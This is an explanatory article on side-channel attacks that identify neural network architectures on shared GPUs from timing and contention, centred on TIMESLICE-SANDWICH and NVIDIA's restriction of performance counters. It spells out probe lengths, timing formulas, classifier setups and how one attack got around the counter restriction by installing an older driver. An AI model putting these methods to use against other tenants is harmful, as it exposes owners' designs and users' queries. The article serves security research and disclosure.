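# Identifying Neural Networks on a Shared GPU by Timing and Contention, Without Performance Counters

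## How can a program learn about a neural network by timing itself?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of small calculations in parallel, and most large neural networks train and run on GPUs. GPUs are expensive, so cloud providers, universities and companies often let several people's programs share one. Programs that share a GPU slow each other down by an amount that depends on what each is computing at the time. A program can therefore learn something about another program on the same GPU by repeatedly timing a small task of its own. In laboratory tests on machines with little else running, the delays were enough to identify the other program's neural network from a list of twenty more than 90% of the time.

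Security researchers call an indirect source of information, such as timing, a side channel. The process running the neural network is the victim. The spy is an ordinary process that shares hardware with the victim. It repeatedly launches a small GPU program, the probe, and records how long each launch takes. The list of times is a trace. The spy never reads the victim's data, so it can learn about the victim only from the trace.

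### The hardware

Programs run work on a GPU through functions called kernels, and a layer of a neural network usually runs as one or more kernels. The GPU spreads a kernel's threads over its basic compute units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, has 132 SMs. As *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes, each SM has its own small, fast L1 cache, and all the SMs share a larger L2 cache. The GPU's own memory sits behind both caches and is much slower. The H100 tested in the paper had a 50 MB L2 cache and 80 GB of memory.

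Each program runs in a context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, with its own address space. Contexts stop programs from reading each other's memory, but the programs still compete for the SMs, the L2 cache and the memory bus. A hardware scheduler decides when each program's kernels run. Most of the research concerns NVIDIA's GPUs, so most of the terms here are NVIDIA's.

### Four ways to share a GPU

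By default, the scheduler uses time slicing. It runs one context for a short period, at most a couple of milliseconds on the GPUs researchers have measured, and then switches to another. According to the *Architecture* page of NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service documentation, kernels from different contexts cannot run concurrently under this arrangement. A program has the whole GPU during its slice, even if it can use only a tenth of it.

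The Multi-Process Service (MPS) is meant to reduce that waste by letting several programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose GPU computing, run at the same time. The programs keep separate address spaces but, according to the *Concepts* page of NVIDIA's guide to its partitioning feature, share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one Linux user at a time. An administrator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA warns against doing so unless isolation between the users can safely be disregarded.

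Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions one physical GPU into instances, up to seven on an A100, each with its own SMs, part of the L2 cache and share of memory. NVIDIA describes each instance's paths through the memory system as separate and isolated. Two programs in the same instance still share it much as they would share a whole GPU.

The fourth arrangement is the virtual GPU, or vGPU, which a cloud provider attaches to a virtual machine. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, distinguish designs that give each virtual machine its own GPU cores from those in which the machines take turns using all the cores. At the time, AMD took the first approach, and Intel and NVIDIA the second. In both designs, each virtual machine has its own driver and libraries, which rules out attacks on flaws in shared GPU software, but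 the machines still share the chip.

### From a layer to a delay

A network's architecture is the types, order, sizes and connections of its layers. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so a layer with 4,096 of each has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Passing a batch of 32 examples through it takes 32 multiplications per weight, about 537 million in total. At four bytes each, the weights occupy 67 MB, more than the H100's L2 cache can hold, so the GPU has to fetch at least some of them from memory on every pass. Doubling the number of outputs doubles the weights and the multiplications. The layer's shape therefore largely determines how much arithmetic its kernel does and how much data the kernel moves, which on a given GPU largely determine how long the kernel runs. A normalisation layer, which only rescales numbers, runs as a different kernel that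 does far less arithmetic per byte moved.

A whole network runs many such kernels in sequence. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 kernel launches in a single inference pass of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model. The kernels take different amounts of time, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that varies from model to model. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, found something similar while training image classifiers. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern of delays spanned more of the probe's timings. *Cache Telepathy* (2018), an earlier attack on CPUs, relied on the same underlying idea, that a network's architecture determines how many matrix multiplications it performs and how large the matrices are.

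Two quite different layers can take the same time, and changing the GPU, the software library or the batch size changes the timings even when the network stays the same. The spy program therefore has to compare whole traces with others recorded under similar conditions, because it can't identify a layer from a single delay.

The victim's kernels can delay the spy in two ways. One is by making the spy's probe wait for its turn on the GPU. Suppose the probe needs 3 ms of GPU time and the scheduler interrupts it to run the victim for 1 ms. The spy measures a little over 4 ms, and the excess over 3 ms is roughly the length of the victim's turn. This can happen even if the two programs don't compete for cache or memory. Kim and colleagues made their probe an empty loop on a single thread, so that it would use almost no GPU resources and the delays would reflect scheduling alone.

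The other form is contention, where both programs run at once and slow down because they need the same hardware. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports an extreme case under MPS, in which a single group of 32 threads issuing constant memory loads could slow another process's kernel by tens to hundreds of times, although the processes shared no data. That experiment was about sabotage, and the slowdowns used for spying are usually much smaller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the probe and the victim on separate GPUs that used the same main memory. The probe's reads took a median of 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread its traffic over a large region of that memory than when it sent data at the same rate to a small one.

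Experiments do not always separate contention from waiting. Liu and colleagues attribute their probe's slowdown to contention for memory and compute units, but Intel's virtual GPUs took turns, so some of the measured delay was probably waiting. A classifier can use either kind of delay, as long as the delays differ between networks. The distinction matters for defence, though, because dividing up a cache does not reduce the time a program waits for its turn.

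### Profile, record, classify

The attacker identifies a network from delays in three phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs known networks next to the probe, labels each trace with the network that produced it, and trains a classifier on the labeled traces. Next, the probe records a trace while the victim runs. Finally, the classifier returns the known network that best matches the new trace.

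In a simple example, Liu and colleagues used a probe that read a random element of an array, squared it and wrote it back, which exercised both memory and compute units. For every workload they collected 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings each, and set aside a fifth of the sequences for testing. Software then calculated more than 1,200 statistics for each sequence, such as its mean and skewness, and they kept the 400 most useful. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, identified the victim's network correctly in every test, though it had only five to choose from. AdaBoost, another standard method, did badly on the same traces, so a poor result may reflect a poor classifier rather than a lack of signal.

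Later attacks use longer lists of timings and train a neural network to find the useful features. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 traces for each of 20 language models, varying the prompts. Each trace contained 15,000 timings, taken every 0.2 ms for three seconds, which they thinned to 3,000 before training.

### What the spy needs

All of this assumes that the spy already has access to the right hardware. The experiments don't address how an attacker would get onto the same machine as a particular victim. The spy must also be able to run its own GPU programs and read a clock, but ordinary users can do both. Kim and colleagues used CUDA's standard timing functions, which have a resolution of half a microsecond, while Gu and colleagues read a cycle counter that any GPU program can access.

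Song and colleagues assume that the spy has no administrator rights and no access to the victim's data, its page tables or the interface through which users send it queries. The spy also cannot read performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as cache misses, because the default policy reserves them for administrators. Motta (2026) makes similar assumptions in *TEXAS*, a thesis on contention in two of the GPU's memory pathways.

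The candidate list is perhaps the most demanding requirement. Liu and colleagues state that their attacker knows which deep learning models are in common use. This assumption is reasonable for many victims. As Adnan Siraj Rakin points out on the blog Computer Architecture Today, most practical applications use some version of an existing model, so finding the architecture often means detecting which one it is. The assumption is much less reasonable for a company with an unpublished design. The classifier that Kim and colleagues trained divides its probability among 20 known networks, so unless the attacker adds a confidence test, it will name one of the 20 whatever the victim is running.

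### Fingerprinting and structure recovery

Fingerprinting means choosing the victim's network from a list. Structure recovery is much harder, because the spy has to work out the layers and their sizes for a network that need not be on any list. Suppose the victim runs VGG-13 and the spy's list contains VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-16. Fingerprinting only has to return the label "VGG-13". Since that design is public, the spy can then look up its ten convolutional and three fully connected layers instead of measuring them. If the victim's owner removes two layers and widens a third, no label on the list is correct, and the spy would have to infer the number, type and width of the layers from the trace.

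Kim and colleagues call their experiment model recovery and Liu and colleagues call theirs model extraction, but both are fingerprinting. Motta used the same traces both for fingerprinting and for estimating details of a network's structure. The classifier told two types of recurrent network apart with an F1 score of 0.96, but a version of the same system gave average estimates between about 80 and 107 for the number of convolutional layers in DenseNet-121, which Motta puts at 120.

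F1 is the usual measure of success in fingerprinting, and it combines two others. Imagine a test with 50 traces from VGG-13 among many from other networks. The classifier labels 52 traces "VGG-13", and 47 of those labels are right. Its precision is 47/52, or 90.4%: the share of its "VGG-13" answers that were correct. Its recall is 47/50, or 94%: the share of the real VGG-13 traces that it found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

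F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 92.2% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier can't earn a high F1 by answering "VGG-13" to everything.

Across three GPUs and 20 networks, Kim and colleagues report an average precision of 94.31%, a recall of 94.50% and an F1 of 94.40%. Random guessing among 20 equally common networks would be right 5% of the time. A classifier with a high average can still repeatedly confuse particular pairs of networks, and the average depends heavily on which networks are included in the test. Motta's F1 was 0.93 for distinguishing DenseNet from MobileNet, which are different families, but only 0.63 for distinguishing three depths of DenseNet.

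### Why an architecture is worth hiding

Designing a good architecture takes skilled work and many failed training runs, so a company may regard it as intellectual property. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker fool the network. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019) tested inputs designed to make a network give a specific wrong answer. They succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time when the attacker did not know the architecture, and 75.9% of the time when the attacker had extracted it. The extraction used memory addresses and bus traffic, not timing. If the victim runs a public model, there is no design to steal, but Gu and colleagues note that the choice of model can still reveal what the victim is using it for. If a service picks a model based on the user's question, the choice can also reveal something about the question.

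The weights, the numbers a network learns in training, usually have very little effect on a kernel's duration, because a GPU normally takes as long to multiply by 0.3 as by 0.7. Networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero are one exception. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) describe a timing attack on such networks in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, but it predicted the network's classifications rather than its weights. *BarraCUDA* (2023) did recover weights from small NVIDIA GPUs, but by measuring the chips' electromagnetic emissions, which a program on a shared server cannot do. For models with billions of weights, Rakin judges that no existing side channel recovers them in a scalable and predictable way. *EZClone* (2023) notes that methods for extracting weights typically assume the attacker already knows the architecture, which a spy can learn by identifying the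 network.

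## What changed when ordinary users lost access to performance counters?

NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters stopped ordinary users from running attacks that depend on them, at least on machines with default settings. It did not stop timing attacks, which don't use the counters. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both depend on the victim disturbing the spy's work.

Without counters, the spy measures the disturbance with a clock. Suppose the probe takes 20% longer than usual. It may have waited for its turn, or the victim may have pushed the probe's data out of the cache, and the spy can't tell which from the time alone. Counters could distinguish the two because they include cache misses, memory traffic and the number of times threads stalled while waiting for data.

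### The 2018 attack

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) presented what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between programs sharing a GPU. Most of the paper is about identifying the websites a person visits from how their browser uses the GPU, but one experiment targeted a neural network.

The victim was a program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks, that trains a small network by back-propagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. The researchers varied its input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. The spy ran alongside it, with at least one block of threads on every SM. Some of the spy's threads used the caches and others used the arithmetic units or the GPU's memory, so the victim would always compete with at least some of them. For each trace, the spy ran 100 kernels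 and read the counters after each kernel.

NVIDIA's profiling tools showed the spy only the counters for its own kernels, but these were enough to reveal the victim's activity. When the victim loaded data into a shared cache, it displaced some of the spy's data, and the spy's next kernel recorded more cache misses. The pattern of misses and memory traffic over the 100 kernels varied with the size of the victim's input layer.

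The researchers trained three standard classifiers on statistical summaries of each counter's readings. The best one compared each new trace with the three most similar traces in its training data, and reached an F1 score of 86.6% and a precision of 88.6%. The most informative counters included those that measured GPU memory writes, cache throughput and stalled instructions.

The result was modest because the attacker already knew which program the victim was running and only had to choose the size of one layer from sizes that also appeared in the training data. This is closer to fingerprinting than to structure recovery. The published figures also come from a single desktop card, the GeForce GTX 745, although the team confirmed the same weaknesses on two other NVIDIA GPUs.

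Naghibijouybari and colleagues doubted that fine-grained timing would work. They argued that a spy could hardly connect one slow memory access to one action by the victim when thousands of threads were active at once. But they also noted that when two programs take turns on the GPU, the spy's timings reveal how long the victim's kernel ran. They did not use this effect against a neural network, but the time-slice attack that Kim and colleagues published in 2026 relies on essentially the same one.

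### How NVIDIA restricted the counters

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. They proposed leaving the measuring interfaces open but making them slower or less precise. They tested this on the interface that reports free GPU memory, which they had used to identify websites. Rounding the figure to the nearest 8 MB or so cut the precision of the website attack to about 7%. They expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test them.

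NVIDIA chose to limit who could read the counters. NVIDIA (2018) responded to the paper on 9 November 2018 and promised a new driver. It rated the problem as low severity, 2.2 out of 10, because it judged that the attack was complex, needed a local account and exposed limited information.

The fix came on 22 February 2019. For GeForce cards, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists the fixed driver versions as 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, along with updates to older versions still in use. The 2018 experiments used version 384.11, which predates all of these fixes.

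Installing the new driver did not by itself close the counters to ordinary users, so a machine updated in early 2019 could still have had them open. According to the bulletin, administrators had to take further action for this particular flaw. NVIDIA's release notes for 419.17, quoted in the forum thread *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, also listed extra steps for shutting out ordinary users.

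According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the restriction began with driver versions 418.43 and 419.17. Kambli (2026), in *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, confirms that the drivers reserve the counters for administrators by default. According to NVIDIA's page on its profiler Nsight Compute, when the restriction is on, a user without administrator rights cannot profile anything, including their own programs, and gets only an error message. This matters because the 2018 spy read only its own counters.

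Administrators can still open the counters to everyone. The cloud provider Crusoe gives its customers instructions for doing this on Kambli's page. Programmers need counters to find out why their code is slow, so some shared research machines may well have them open.

NVIDIA has also made the permissions more specific. Since driver release R565, a Linux user can read the counters with a performance-monitoring privilege instead of full administrator rights. Release R610 added separate permissions that an administrator can give to a single user or group. One of these, profiler-context, covers only activity within a program's own context, while profiler-device also covers the GPU as a whole. Granting even the narrower permission on a shared machine may reopen the channel used in the 2018 attack, which needed only the counters for the spy's own kernels.

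### Leaky DNN used counters too

*Leaky DNN* (2020) is a well-known attack on neural networks in training. Later papers often describe it as a timing attack, but timing is only part of how it works. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, write in their survey that it recovered architectural details and layer dimensions from delays during context switches. If it had relied on those delays alone, it would be strong evidence that a clock is enough to recover a network's structure.

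Context switching was central to the attack, mainly because it let the spy take more samples. The GPU alternated between the victim and the spy many times during training, and on each of its turns the spy could run a kernel and take another reading. The readings were performance counter values, which the spy obtained through CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for building profiling tools. The victims were a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers, and two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16.

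By then NVIDIA had restricted the counters, and the 419.17 release notes list CUPTI among the tools that need them. The attack got around this by installing an older driver in the spy's virtual machine. Someone who rents a whole virtual machine usually has the administrator rights to do that. An ordinary user of a shared server does not, and neither does a program in a container, which uses the host's driver. According to NVIDIA's documentation, profiling inside a container works only if an administrator enables it on the host or starts the container with extra privileges.

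Drivers from before the restriction also cannot run newer GPUs such as the H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022, three years after the restriction. On current hardware, the attacker would need a provider that gives tenants access to the counters through a modern driver. *Leaky DNN* is therefore good evidence of what counters reveal about a network's layers, but weak evidence of what an unprivileged attacker can recover from timing alone.

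### What an ordinary program can still read

The restriction left several other sources of information available. Clocks are the most useful of these, and they remain available because a GPU would be very hard to program if programmers couldn't time their own code.

CUDA's event timers are the simplest alternative to performance counters. A program places markers before and after a kernel in its queue of GPU work, and CUDA reports the time between them. Kim and colleagues found that this interval includes any turns other programs take, which a spy on a time-sliced GPU wants to measure.

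The cycle counter counts ticks of the clock that drives an SM. At 2 GHz, a tick lasts half a nanosecond, a thousandth of the event timer's half-microsecond resolution. Despite its name, the cycle counter is an ordinary clock, not one of the restricted performance counters. But it may not run all the time. Kim and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace GPUs, it stops during other programs' time slices.

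In the earlier example of a 3 ms probe that the victim interrupts for 1 ms, the event timer shows about 4 ms. A 2 GHz cycle counter on an Ada GPU shows about 6 million ticks, the same as without the victim, because it stops during the interruption. If it kept running, it would show about 8 million. Some earlier attacks used a home-made clock, a GPU thread that only counts, which has the same problem because it pauses with the rest of the program. The cycle counter works better when the spy and victim run at the same time, because it keeps counting while the victim slows the spy down.

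GPU programs can also read a global timer, which gives the time in nanoseconds. Unlike the cycle counter, which counts the SM's clock cycles, it measures elapsed time, so changes in clock speed do not distort it. The timer's update interval depends on the GPU and can be much longer than a nanosecond, so two readings taken close together can return the same value.

Other readings describe the state of the GPU, such as its free memory, which a CUDA function reports. Naghibijouybari and colleagues could query such figures about 16,000 times a second. When a victim loads a model, the drop in free memory roughly indicates the model's size. For instance, the weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B take up about 2.6 GB at two bytes each. The size estimate can shorten a list of candidate models, but free memory gives little information about individual layers, because software such as PyTorch tends to reserve memory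 in large blocks and reuse it.

The command-line tool nvidia-smi reports utilisation, the percentage of a recent period in which at least one kernel was running, so a tiny kernel counts as much as one that fills every SM. The period is also long, between a sixth of a second and a second depending on the GPU. Gu and colleagues' attack on partitioned GPUs took a timing every 0.2 ms, or more than 800 in even the shortest of these periods. Utilisation can show when a victim starts and stops working, but the layers of most networks run far too quickly to show up in it.

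In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues looked at parts of the GPU outside the SMs. They found that users without administrator rights can read the utilisation of the video encoder and decoder through NVML, the library nvidia-smi is built on. A network that analyses video may well use the decoder, which a text-only language model does not need.

### Does a given attack depend on counters?

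Whether an attack needs performance counters depends on what the spy records while the victim is running, because that is the data the classifier has to work with. The word "contention" in a paper's title or abstract is not enough to tell. The 2018 attack and the attack through shared main memory by Song and colleagues both relied on contention, but the 2018 attack needed counters and the other needed only a clock.

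| Attack | What the spy recorded | Does the restriction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Counters for its own kernels | Yes |
| *Leaky DNN* | Counters, through CUPTI | Yes, unless the attacker controls the driver |
| Kim and colleagues | Event times for an empty loop | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Cycle-counter timings of its own work | No |
| Song and colleagues | Time taken by its own memory reads | No |

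The hardware in the 2026 experiments supports the answers in the last three rows. Gu and colleagues used an H100, and Kim and colleagues tested several GPUs, including an Ada Lovelace model. NVIDIA released both in 2022, so every driver that supports them postdates the restriction. Turing, the oldest generation that Kim and colleagues tested, dates from 2018 and could run an earlier driver, but they used the same timing method on all three generations and state that it needs no privileged access to counters. Song and colleagues explicitly assume that the spy cannot read the counters.

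Timing attacks still work without access to performance counters, and they can be accurate. We can't conclude that clocks work better than counters from the 94.40% F1 score of Kim and colleagues and the 86.6% from 2018, because the experiments were too different. Kim and colleagues distinguished 20 complete networks, while the 2018 experiment distinguished sizes of a single layer, using a different GPU and classifier.

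Losing the counters probably hinders structure recovery more than fingerprinting. Fingerprinting can use a delay whatever its cause, but working out the size of an unfamiliar layer is much easier if the attacker knows whether the layer was slow because it did a lot of arithmetic or because it moved a lot of data. Without counters, which measure the two separately, the attacker can measure only their combined effect on timing.

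Counters can also help someone develop a timing attack that doesn't read them. Researchers with administrator rights on their own machine may use counters to discover an effect, such as a delay caused by cache misses, and then build an attack that detects the delay with a clock. A real attacker could prepare in the same way on another GPU of the same model, and restricting counters on the shared machine would not prevent this.

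## What do the GPU's time slices reveal about a neighbour's model?

When two programs take turns on a GPU, a spy can measure how long the victim's turns last. During training, the lengths follow a repeating pattern that depends on the network's architecture. Kim and colleagues' attack, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, uses this pattern. Each timing covers one of the victim's turns sandwiched between two of the spy's.

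The spy learns how long the victim used the GPU but not which operations it ran. A 1.5 ms turn looks the same whether the victim spent it on a convolution or on rescaling numbers.

### When a turn ends

The scheduler cycles through the programs that have work waiting and gives each a turn. According to Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, a turn ends when the program runs out of work or when it reaches a limit of about 2 ms and the scheduler interrupts it.

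The attack depends on turns that end early. A program with only 0.5 ms of work ready gets a turn of about 0.5 ms, so the spy can tell from the length of the victim's turn how much work was ready. If every turn lasted exactly 2 ms, the spy would measure the same delay whatever the victim was running.

Neural networks often have short gaps between kernels, when they have no work for the GPU. For *Berth*, a paper on sharing GPUs efficiently, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on an A100 in batches of eight images. Each batch took 5.3 ms, but the GPU was busy for only 68% of that time.

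The 2 ms limit was already known. Gilman and Walls (*Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, 2021) had measured slices of about 2 ms on an RTX 3090. Bakita and Anderson (*Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, 2024) found the same on a GTX 1060, a card from 2016. These researchers wanted to make GPUs faster or more predictable. Kim and colleagues believe they were the first to show that the scheduling itself leaks information from real applications.

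### Finding the limit

To measure the limit on an RTX 3080, Kim and colleagues gradually lengthened their probe until the scheduler began to interrupt it. The probe was the empty, single-threaded loop described earlier, so they could set its length by changing the number of iterations. In the background they ran a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices, with a kernel that took about 1.8 ms.

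They increased the probe's length from 0.5 ms to 10 ms in steps of 0.5 ms. At each length, they timed it 50 times alone and 50 times alongside the background program. The two sets of timings were nearly the same for probes up to 2.0 ms long. These probes could finish within a single turn, and the time they spent waiting for that turn did not count because the timer starts only when the GPU reaches the first marker.

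When the probe reached 2.5 ms, the shared timings jumped to about 2 ms above the unshared ones. The probe no longer fitted into one turn, so the background program ran in the middle of it. The background program's kernel accounted for 1.8 ms of the delay, and Kim and colleagues attribute the other 0.2 ms to overhead. The delay stayed at about 2 ms for probes of up to 4.0 ms, then rose again at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms, each time because the probe needed one more turn.

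The researchers then repeated the test between 1.5 and 2.5 ms in steps of 0.1 ms. The interruptions began at 2.1 ms. They got the same result with a graphics program that drew a rotating square, although its timings varied more.

The limit must therefore lie between 2.0 and 2.1 ms, and Kim and colleagues use both figures. Khodabandehlou and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver sets the slice to 2.048 ms on the A100. This value also fits the jumps on the RTX 3080. Two, three and four slices of 2.048 ms last 4.096, 6.144 and 8.192 ms, and the next lengths Kim and colleagues tested were 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms.

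Kim and colleagues found the same limit on all three of their GPUs, which came from successive generations. They only had to adjust the number of loop iterations, since a faster GPU finishes the same loop sooner. But the limit is a setting that can be changed. Khodabandehlou and colleagues found that a program on the A100 could wait 34 or 43 ms for its turn under the two longer settings that NVIDIA offers. A spy on a machine with one of these settings would have to measure the limit again and choose a different probe.

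### From a timing to the length of a turn

Once the spy knows the limit, it can choose a probe that the scheduler will interrupt a known number of times. The measured time is then roughly

T = B + n × (d + 0.2 ms),

where B is the time the probe takes alone, n is the number of victim turns that fall inside the measurement, and d is the length of each of those turns. The 0.2 ms is the overhead per interruption.

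Kim and colleagues tested three probe lengths against a victim whose kernel took 0.5 ms. The formula reproduces all three of their readings:

| Probe alone (B) | Victim turns captured (n) | Calculation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ms | 1 | 2.5 + 1 × 0.7 = 3.2 ms | about 3.2 ms |
| 4.5 ms | 2 | 4.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 5.9 ms | about 5.9 ms |
| 6.5 ms | 3 | 6.5 + 3 × 0.7 = 8.6 ms | about 8.6 ms |

The overhead is probably mostly time spent switching between programs. On the A100, Khodabandehlou and colleagues timed a tiny kernel that took 0.05 ms alone and typically 0.27 ms when the GPU had to interrupt another program first. They estimated that a switch takes about 0.2 ms, although this may differ on an RTX 3080.

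Kim and colleagues chose the 2.5 ms probe for the attack. It runs for about 2.1 ms, pauses while the victim uses the GPU, and then runs for the remaining 0.4 ms. The spy can find the length of the victim's turn by subtracting the probe's 2.5 ms and the 0.2 ms of overhead from the reading. A reading of 3.2 ms means a turn of 0.5 ms, and a reading of 4.5 ms means a turn of 1.8 ms. Since no turn can exceed the limit, readings should not go much above 4.8 ms when the victim is the only other program.

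The spy probably misses about half of the victim's turns. After each probe finishes, the spy has nothing to run on the GPU until the CPU reads the result and launches the next probe. The scheduler gives the GPU to the victim during this gap, when the spy's timer isn't running. The trace therefore samples only some of the victim's turns, but that is enough if the pattern repeats.

The attack also slows the victim down, because the victim has to wait while an empty loop has the whole GPU to itself.

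### Why one turn works better than three

A longer probe captures more of the victim's turns, so it adds up the changes in their length. If each turn grows by 0.5 ms, a probe that captures one turn takes 0.5 ms longer, while a probe that captures three takes 1.5 ms longer, which may be easier to detect.

Kim and colleagues compared the three probes on victims that ran the same kernel repeatedly, with kernel lengths from 0.5 to 2.0 ms. They took 2,500 timings for each combination of probe and victim. With the 2.5 ms probe, the timings for each victim formed a tight cluster, well separated from the others. The longer probes also produced clusters, but with some stray readings between them. The researchers attribute these to the longer probes capturing work across two or three turns.

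Another problem with long probes is that they measure only the sum of the victim's turns, which differ in length in a real network. Suppose the victim has a turn of 0.5 ms followed by one of 1.5 ms. The 4.5 ms probe takes 4.5 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 6.9 ms, the same as if both turns lasted 1.0 ms. If the 2.5 ms probe captured the same turns one at a time, it would take 3.2 and 4.2 ms in the first case and 3.7 ms both times in the second.

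Victim kernels longer than a slice give ambiguous readings, even with the short probe. The scheduler splits a 3.0 ms kernel into a turn of about 2.1 ms and another of about 0.9 ms, and the probe may capture either. If it captures the first, it reads 4.8 ms, as it would for any kernel that fills a slice. If it captures the second, it reads 3.6 ms, as it would for a kernel that took only 0.9 ms. When Kim and colleagues tested victims with kernels of 2.5 to 4.0 ms, each victim produced several groups of timings, and the longer probes produced even more.

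How much this matters depends on the network. Khodabandehlou and colleagues measured kernels during training on the A100. The longest in ResNet-50 took 1.7 ms, so every kernel could fit into a single slice. The longest in BERT-large, a language model, took 15.3 ms, which would fill seven slices and use about 1 ms of an eighth. About half of BERT-large's GPU time went to kernels of 2.05 ms or more. Kim and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a model like BERT-large might be harder to recognise because more of its turns would last the full slice.

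Short kernels can also fill a time slice, because programs that train networks usually queue many kernels in advance and several can run in one slice. The spy measures how long the victim worked before it ran out of work or reached the slice's time limit. This time is often not the length of any one kernel, so it is hard to draw conclusions about single layers.

### What training looks like to the spy

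For each batch of images, training runs the batch through the network, calculates the error and adjusts the weights. The kernels are largely the same for every batch, so the pattern of turns on the GPU repeats. Kim and colleagues could see the repetition clearly when they plotted 12,000 timings for each of eight networks.

The full list contained 20 networks from PyTorch's example program for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight were versions of VGG, eight were from the ResNet family and four were versions of ShuffleNet V2. Many differ in only one respect, so they are harder to tell apart than unrelated designs.

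In the VGG networks, extra layers lengthen the part of the pattern with readings around 4.5 ms, which correspond to turns of about 1.8 ms. Half of the VGG versions use batch normalisation between their layers. In VGG-13, this step added a series of readings between 3.0 and 4.0 ms, or turns of 0.3 to 1.3 ms. Normalisation kernels do little arithmetic, so the GPU may finish them faster than the CPU can queue new ones, which would end the turns early. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Kim and colleagues did not match individual readings to kernels.

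In the ResNet family, most readings fell between 4.5 and 5.0 ms. These correspond to turns of 1.8 to 2.3 ms, which nearly fill the slice. The top of the range is slightly above the limit, presumably because the overhead isn't always exactly 0.2 ms. If almost every turn is full, the turns can't differ much in length, but the number of turns before the pattern repeats can vary. ResNeXt-50, which splits each block of layers into 32 parallel paths, had a longer pattern than ResNet-50. Wide ResNet-50-2, which doubles the number of filters per convolutional layer, had an even longer one.

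The four versions of ShuffleNet have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters. In the two that the researchers plotted, the patterns were similar in length but the readings differed. Extra filters did not lengthen the pattern as they did in Wide ResNet. Kim and colleagues think this is because ShuffleNet's designers optimised it to use less memory and computation.

A spy needs both the length of the pattern and the values within it, because VGG-11, ResNet-50 and the ShuffleNet versions all produced patterns of similar length and could be told apart only by their values.

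Gilman and Walls provide separate evidence that networks use the GPU in bursts of different lengths. On an RTX 3090, kernels longer than 1 ms took up 57% of training time for ResNet-50 and 42% for VGG-19, but only 7% for ResNet-152 and 3% for AlexNet. These differences reflect both architecture and batch size. ResNet-50 trained on 128 images at a time and ResNet-152 on 64, and larger batches generally make each kernel run longer.

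### The classifier

Kim and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to recognise the patterns. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn that certain readings tend to follow others. Liu and colleagues instead used a random forest whose only inputs were statistics calculated from each sequence.

The order of turns matters because two networks can have the same mix of turn lengths. For example, one network might alternate between turns of 0.5 and 1.5 ms, while another has ten turns of 0.5 ms followed by ten of 1.5 ms. The average and spread are the same for both, so telling them apart by their turns requires the order.

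The classifier was small by current standards, with two LSTM layers of 128 units each and an output for each of the 20 candidates. It took the readings in windows of ten.

### How well it worked

For profiling, the researchers recorded 100 training epochs of each network. An epoch is one pass through the training images, here 4,000 chosen at random from ImageNet. They then recorded 50 more epochs per network for testing, which gave 1,000 test traces. They did this once with the victim training on the same images as in profiling and once with it training on different ones.

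The overall F1 score of 94.40% is the average of these results from three GPUs:

| GPU | Generation | Images seen in profiling | Images not seen in profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace | 95.75% | 94.43% |
| Average | | 94.80% | 94.00% |

The attack worked about equally well on all three GPU generations, so it does not depend on a quirk of one chip. The averages with and without new images differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance.

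This check is important because an attacker will rarely have the victim's training data. The result is unsurprising, though, because the training program resizes all images to the same dimensions before the network processes them, so the GPU does almost the same work whatever the images show. Changing the batch size, the software version or the GPU model would be a harder test. The experiment did not test a classifier trained on one GPU against a victim on another, so an attacker should expect to need the same model of GPU for profiling.

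The paper is inconsistent about how much profiling data the classifier needed. Kim and colleagues say they collected 20,000 samples, counting each epoch as one sample, but 100 epochs for each of 20 networks make 2,000. They repeat both figures when describing how they trained the classifier. In a separate experiment on websites, they did collect 20,000 samples under each scheduling arrangement, 100 for each of 200 sites, so the number may have come from there by mistake. The discrepancy doesn't change the scores, which come from the test traces, but it leaves the amount of profiling data uncertain by a factor of ten.

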